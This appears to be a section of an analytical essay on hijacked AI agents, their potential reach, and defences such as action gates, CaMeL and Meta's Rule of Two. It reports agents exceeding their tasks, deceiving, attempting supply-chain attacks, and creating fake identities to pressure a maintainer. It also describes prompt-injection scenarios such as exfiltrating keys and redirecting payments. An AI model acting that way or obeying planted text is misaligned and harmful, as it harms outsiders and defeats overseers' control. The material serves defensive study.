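Agents had overstepped before the Hugging Face attack, on a much smaller scale. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 earlier cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught all the cases. METR chose 18 of the cases from its own tests because they were interesting, and most of the others came from companies' public documents, so the list can't show how common such behaviour is.

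A second case of agents acting against outsiders followed within days of OpenAI's disclosure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July during a cybersecurity evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical paper, which reports 19 such actions in 122 attempts at two challenges. The actions occurred in 10 of the attempts, or about 8%, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026). All 19 actions failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

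AISI had given these agents internet access on purpose (Cai and Satter, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches*), so they hadn't escaped from anything. It had also turned off some safeguards and, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, hadn't explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. That is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its models' two actions had used the internet in ways the test's prompt prohibited, as reported in eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*.

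Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the summer's incidents had different causes but shared one failure: nobody was monitoring the agents. OpenAI's findings support this, as the company estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

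In the AISI case, the agents also needed a person's approval, an obstacle that the agents at OpenAI mostly avoided. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that the agents tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who had to approve the change.

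## How far can the damage spread, and which limits hold?

The agents at OpenAI started with permission to install software packages and ended up controlling servers at two companies. Someone reading a list of the permissions OpenAI had given them would have learned very little about the harm they could do. That harm is the last factor in the expected-loss formula, and it depends on the agent's reach, which is everything the agent can affect with the permissions it has or can obtain.

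### The same hijack in two places

Suppose a company runs two agents. One is an email summariser that can only read an employee's inbox and write that employee a summary. The other is an engineering agent that reads bug reports from the public, runs commands, changes code and holds credentials for the company's cloud account. Both read the same planted instruction to collect every access key they can find and send the keys to an outside address, and both try to carry it out.

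The mail summariser may well find keys, since people email them to each other, but it has no way to send them out. The most it can do for the attacker is mislead its user, perhaps by leaving out a warning from the bank. A more capable model would write a more convincing summary, but it couldn't send anything either.

The engineering agent already has keys and a way to send them. It may also be able to create new accounts, read customers' data or change a program that other people will run.

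Suppose 1% of such messages hijack each agent. Suppose also that an older model completes the attacker's goal in 78% of hijacks and a newer one in 100%, the lowest and highest rates for Claude models in RedTeamCUA's fifty-case test. A misleading summary costs the company $2,000, and the theft of the engineering agent's keys costs $100,000. Under these assumptions, switching to the newer model raises the summariser's expected loss per message from $15.60 to $20.

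Suppose that the engineering agent's newer model also uses those keys to take control of the whole cloud account in one hijack out of ten, causing $5 million in harm each time. The average harm per hijack is then $590,000, and the expected loss per message rises from $780 to $5,900. To offset that increase, the share of messages that hijack the newer model would have to fall from 1% to about 0.13%. For the summariser, the share would only have to fall to 0.78%.

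The prices are invented, but the difference between the two agents doesn't depend much on them. One agent can cause no more loss than a bad summary would, while the loss from the other grows with whatever it obtains.

### What counts as reach

The permissions an agent starts with usually exceed what it needs. As *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) explains, an agent's needs vary with the task and change as it discovers new steps, so a single set of permissions broad enough for all its tasks is too broad for most of them. Agents also often use more powerful tools than necessary. In a 544-scenario test the paper cites, 6 of 11 agents did so in over 30% of cases. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there.

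The permissions an agent could obtain are harder to list, because they include those that exist by mistake. For two weeks, staff at the AI Security Institute used several leading models to look for configuration mistakes in a trial version of the institute's research platform. They found and fixed several, including a previously unnoticed one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. A hijacked engineering agent that found such a mistake would in effect hold the permissions of everyone it could impersonate. The search would be much the same if the aim were to exploit the flaws.

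The damage can also continue after the hijacked session ends. A false memory can steer an agent in a later session, and at OpenAI one group of agents used keys that another group had left behind.

### Agents that trust each other

An agent can also act through other agents, if they do what it asks. To test how readily they do, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, gave 18 models access to a computer's command line and tried to get each one to install a program that hands control of the computer to an attacker. The same request came from the model's user, from a document it looked up, or from another agent.

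Of the 18 models, 17 ran the program when the request came from the user, 15 when it was in a document, and all 18 when it came from another agent. Some models had therefore recognised the request as malicious but still carried it out for another agent.

These figures count models, not attempts, so they don't show how often each model gave in. The researchers used minimal instructions, such as a request to work "efficiently and securely", to measure what the models would do without help. The receiving agent's only job was to carry out other agents' instructions, so its obedience is less surprising. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may comply less often. But the result matches Triedman and colleagues' finding that a stranger's text gained authority as agents in a group passed it along.

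If the mail summariser can hand tasks to the engineering agent, it can reach the cloud account through that agent. An attacker would have to tell a weak summariser to ask for help, but a resourceful summariser might think of it on its own.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes a way to prevent this. Each request would carry a record of every agent that had passed it on, and the agent at the end could use only the permissions that all of them share:

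permissions for the request = summariser's permissions ∩ engineering agent's permissions

On the summariser's behalf, the engineering agent could then only read that employee's mail, and only if the engineering agent also had access to it. An attacker would then have no reason to hijack a weak agent to reach a strong one. This limit doesn't protect an engineering agent that reads the planted text directly.

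### How capability raises the ceiling

Tests of hacking skill give some idea of how much a capable agent could obtain. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on the network of a small company with weak defences. According to the AI Security Institute, which built the test, the attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average.

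By November, two OpenAI models could break into a much better defended network in every run they finished. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security controls and no attack route planted by its designers. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the median solution took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the Institute hadn't seen in these tests before.

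A company that replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with one of the Astra models could greatly increase the damage a hijack might do, even if it left every permission unchanged. Sol's failures also may not show the limit of what it can do. The AI Security Institute thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting. Sol was also one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, where hundreds of agents shared what they found, so a test of one agent working alone can underestimate the possible damage.

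Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the conditions that helped the models. The Institute had turned off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking. The network had automatic defences, but nobody was watching it or responding. A setup error gave the models more initial access than the Institute intended, although they had no login credentials or internet connection. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users.

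The setup error makes the result less informative about attackers who start outside a network, but more informative about hijacked agents, which are already inside. The invented engineering agent would start with more access than the models had, because it holds credentials.

Using this skill for an attacker would be much harder than using it in the Institute's test, where the models were told to break in and had no conflicting instructions. A hijacked agent would have to adopt the goal from planted text and pursue it for about 15 hours, with its user's request still in the prompt and its normal safeguards on. Many ordinary sessions end long before that. The agent would probably also have to go unnoticed by whoever looks after the network or whoever pays for its running time.

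Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved more challenges than GPT-5.6 Sol in tests with real software and hardware, but neither model solved any in the top category, called Elite. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% at each of these levels.

### Rules about actions and rules about outcomes

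The most common kind of limit is a check on each action before it happens. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) presents one in which the agent proposes an action in a fixed format and separate software decides whether to allow it. Each approval works once, and only for the exact command it covers, so the agent can't get approval for a harmless command and then run a different one. On a benchmark of 313 cases, the check reduced the attack success rate from 98.3% to 7.7%, but the software also wrongly refused 11.1% of legitimate actions.

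A gate that lets 7.7% of attacks through is much weaker against an agent that keeps trying. If the agent has ten different ways to do the harm, and each independently has a 7.7% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one works is 55%. The true figure could be far lower if the gate's mistakes all have the same cause. Jing's benchmark uses fixed cases, so it doesn't measure what a real agent would do after a refusal.

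A check also has to examine the details of each action. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AgentDojo. A user asks a banking agent to read a landlord's notice and raise the monthly rent payment from 1,100 to 1,200. An attacker has planted an instruction in the notice to redirect the user's Spotify subscription payment to the attacker's account. Both changes use the same tool, so a rule that allows or forbids whole tools must either let the theft through or block the rent change.

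Benchmarks can easily miss such a gap. If the agent ignores the planted text, it never proposes the theft, and the check gets credit for stopping an attack it would have allowed. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested five defences on actions the agent never took and the task didn't need. They weighted each wrongly allowed action by its harm, so allowing one payment to a stranger counts as much as allowing 27 needless reads. The privilege a defence leaves open may do no harm today, but they point out that a later injection or a more capable agent could use it.

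Stricter defences didn't always make the agent complete fewer of its ordinary tasks. Two of the five defences left almost the same amount of privilege open (the difference was less than 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the agent completed 37 percentage points more of its ordinary tasks under the slightly stricter one. Another defence was strict partly because it refused actions that the agent was entitled to take for its task.

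The scores also shifted when the researchers asked the same questions again. If a check refuses an action once and allows it the next time, a persistent agent can get past it by trying again.

Even a perfect check on single actions can miss a harmful combination. The engineering agent may need to read confidential files and send messages outside the company, but if it reads a file and then sends a message, it may be stealing. Tallam argues that most existing permission systems can't deal with this because they check each request separately. A rule about the outcome would take earlier steps into account. For instance, once the agent has read something confidential, the harness could block all outside messages for the rest of the session.

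Such a rule works no matter how many ways of sending a message the agent can think of, as long as every one passes through the check. The record of refused results that Lian and colleagues gave their harness worked this way, though a real harness will miss some forbidden results. The blunt version of the rule also interferes with ordinary work, since an agent that has read a confidential contract may have a good reason to email the courier. Tallam has measured parts of the design and found that each decision takes a few millionths of a second, but has not run a full test with working agents.

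### Taking access away

Even a very persistent agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, so removing access is the most direct way to set a limit it can't get around.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several things a company can limit: which tools the agent sees, whether it may use a given tool at the current step, which files, recipients or amounts it may specify, how much data comes back, and what it may delegate to another agent. For example, while the engineering agent investigates a bug in one service, it might get a credential that can read only that service's logs and expires afterwards.

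Some newer systems work out the necessary permissions from the user's request, so people don't have to specify them. But requests can be ambiguous, and according to the paper, a manipulated prompt may contain requests that go beyond what the user intended.

Removing an agent's access fails if the agent can get it back, as OpenAI's test agents did when they twice found a way onto the internet. Designers therefore have to consider what the remaining access could lead to. Restricting access also hinders legitimate work, since the agents that Davidovich and colleagues tested completed fewer tasks under the strictest policy.

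### Keeping strangers' text away from decisions

Another approach lets the agent keep its tools but stops outside text from influencing how it uses them. Debenedetti and others proposed the best-known design of this kind, CaMeL, in 2025. It uses two language models, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. A planning model, which sees no outside text, reads the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps. Ordinary software then runs the program and makes the tool calls. When a step requires understanding outside text, the program passes the text to a second model, which has no tools and can only return an answer.

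For the repository assistant, the program might fetch the open issues, have the second model summarise them, and show the result to the programmer. The stranger's comment could distort the summary, but it couldn't make the assistant look for keys, because the program has no such step and the comment arrives too late to add one.

Planted text can still change the information the program uses. For example, if the user asks an agent to send a report to the address given in a document, an attacker can change that address. CaMeL therefore tracks where each piece of information came from and who may read it, and a policy can stop the program from sending private data to the wrong person.

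In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with groups of agents. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several specialised agents under an orchestrator and ran 949 attack cases with each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when every agent ran it. The improvement came mostly from two older models, GPT-4.1 (36.1% to 0.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6% to 0.4%). No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, although the researchers caution that attacks adapted to the model might have done better.

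All the remaining successes happened where one agent passed work to another. In a separate demonstration, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, but an attacker has planted instructions in the applicant database. The orchestrator never obeys these instructions, but it pastes the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emails the applicants' details to the attacker. CaMeL had protected each agent separately, which left the group open to attack.

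Peters-Gill and colleagues then gave the agents separate channels for instructions and data. After that, no attack succeeded against any of the models. With 949 cases, the true success rate could still be up to about 0.4% per model. The team didn't switch on any policies about where data may go, so the experiment doesn't test that part of CaMeL's protection.

CaMeL's protection lowered the success rate on a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and the separate channels lowered it by another 3.2. One reason is that the planning model has to write its program before it gets any results, so it can't adjust the plan if a result is unexpected. The loss was smaller for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, at 13.4 points for CaMeL and 0.85 for the separate channels. Stronger models apparently plan better under these restrictions, so the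 loss may keep shrinking as models improve.

CaMeL holds up well against resourcefulness because text from strangers never reaches the planning model. However good that model is at finding ways around obstacles, an attacker can't use that skill. The same separation also keeps out text that the agent would benefit from following, such as a project's guide for contributors.

### Two properties out of three

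Meta has suggested a simpler rule for designers. In the version quoted in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Meta intends the rule to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse planted instructions. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives the example of an email assistant that has all three properties because it reads messages from strangers, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. The invented mail summariser lacks the third property and so satisfies the rule, but the engineering agent breaks it. Its company could stop it from reading the public's bug reports, take away its credentials, or prevent it from changing anything or sending messages, but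 each restriction would remove a large part of its job.

A rule like this has no fixed success rate, because its effect depends on how thoroughly the designer removes the third property. An agent that starts with no way to communicate externally may find one, as OpenAI's agents did. Memory can also defeat a limit that applies to only one session at a time. An agent might store part of a stranger's text in one session, then handle private data and send messages in a later session that seems to have no untrustworthy input.

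A diagram that accompanies the rule labels any combination of two properties "Safe", which is too strong because the mail summariser can still mislead its user. The claim in the rule's text is only that the rule avoids the most serious consequences.

### Asking a person

If every harmful route requires a person's approval, that person should be able to stop an agent no matter how many routes it finds. In practice, though, people approve nearly every request. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, one company reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of the requests they saw.

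The 93% approval rate doesn't show how often people approve harmful requests. If one request in a thousand comes from a hijacked agent, users could refuse all of those and still approve 93% overall. But people who have said yes all day may not read the next request closely. If they approved 93% of harmful requests too, an agent that asked again after a refusal would get approval 99.5% of the time. According to the same paper, approval systems rarely account for how often the agent has already asked.

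Human confirmation works better when the person approving has better information. In RedTeamCUA, Operator's warnings about suspected planted instructions stopped far more attacks than its ordinary requests for approval. But an agent can put pressure on the person whose approval it needs, as some did with an open-source maintainer in the AI Security Institute's tests. The main drawback of confirmation is that it takes people's time, and a company that uses agents to save time will be tempted to require less confirmation.

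### Training agents to refuse, stop and ask

Training makes agents refuse more harmful requests. OpenAI reports that, in its tests, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The requests in these tests come from the user, but a hijacked agent gets them from text that may look like part of its job.

The same model did worse in a test of what it does on its own initiative. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes simulations in which the model was given a hacking evaluation that didn't include attacking outsiders. Astra took unauthorised attack actions more often than Sol or GPT-5.5. The Institute had turned off the separate classifiers meant to block such actions, so the result applies to the model and not the public product.

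In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding finds some comedy in this because OpenAI's announcement had praised Astra for "respecting task boundaries". Both results could be right, since refusing someone else's harmful request is different from noticing that one's own plan has gone too far. A hijacked engineering agent would need to do both, rejecting the planted text and stopping when the attacker's goal leads it into systems unrelated to the bug.

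Trained caution also depends on who seems to be asking. Every model that resisted the malicious text in Lupinacci and colleagues' tests complied when another agent made the request. An attacker needs to find only one situation that training didn't cover.

### The limits compared

The figures below come from different tests with different attacks, so they can't be used to rank the limits. They do show which limits have measured effects and what drawbacks those limits have.

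| Limit | Measured effect | Measured cost | What could still defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on single actions (Jing) | Attack success fell from 98.3% to 7.7% | Refused 11.1% of legitimate actions | Another action, or a series of permitted ones |
| Rule on outcomes (Lian and colleagues) | Circumvention of high-risk refusals fell from 63% to 0% | Recovery from faults fell from 83% to 82% | A tool or result the rule doesn't cover |
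| Less access (Davidovich and colleagues) | Not measured against attacks | Task success fell from 72.5% to 65.1% | Getting the access back |
| CaMeL (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | Attack success fell from 12.9% to 0.2% | Task success fell by 21.6 points (13.4 for the strongest models) | False information, or text passed between agents |
| Rule of Two (Meta) | Depends on the property removed | Loss of that function | Gaining the missing property |
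| Human confirmation, with warnings (Liao and colleagues) | Attack success was 7.6% with a careful user and 30.9% with a careless one | People's time | Asking again, or a tired user |
| Training (OpenAI) | Harmful requests that got through fell from 41% to 8.5% | Not reported | Situations that training didn't cover |

### Does a limit have to work without the agent's help?

Jing argues that software outside the model has to control what the agent's proposals can do. A stronger claim is that a limit holds only if it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. There is good reason to believe this, because a hijack changes what the agent is trying to do, so a limit that relies on the agent's good intentions may fail when the user needs it.

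The claim is mostly right about guarantees. Nobody has trained an agent that never falls for planted text, and an agent that has only the text to go on can't tell every forged request from a genuine one. An outside limit can make some actions impossible, but only if people set it up correctly, and they often don't. OpenAI's package store gave its agents a route to the internet, the AI Security Institute misconfigured its own test, and CaMeL's protection had a gap between agents. A more capable agent can find more of these mistakes. Some outside limits also depend on a language model's judgment.

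Written instructions and a production harness can reduce losses. A single written rule was enough to make two of Lim and Neo's three models leave a locked file alone in all 100 runs. OpenAI found that its production harness and instructions could cut the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure more than 100-fold. A company would be foolish to give up these measures, although neither would guarantee anything against a determined attacker.

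Cooperation also affects how well outside limits work, because a cooperative agent tests them less often. With the gate that lets through 7.7% of attacks, the attacker's chance of success stays at that level if the agent stops and asks after its first refusal, but rises to 55% if the agent tries ten independent routes. Training an agent to stop when it is blocked can therefore cut the attacker's chance about sevenfold. How much of that training survives a hijack is unknown. In the one small experiment that bears on this, by Ahad and colleagues, most blocked agents returned to the user's task, though the guard may have left them no other way to finish the attacker's.

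Limiting the damage from a hijacked mail summariser hardly depends on how the agent behaves, because its company can make sure that it has no way to send anything or give orders to other agents. The engineering agent can't do its job without reading strangers' reports, using credentials and changing code, so its company has to accept some risk and rely partly on the agent's training. The company can rely on training less by, for example, having a separate model with no tools read each bug report and fill in a form with fixed fields, such as the program's name, the version number and the error code. The engineering agent would then see only the form, which leaves a stranger very little room to write an instruction.
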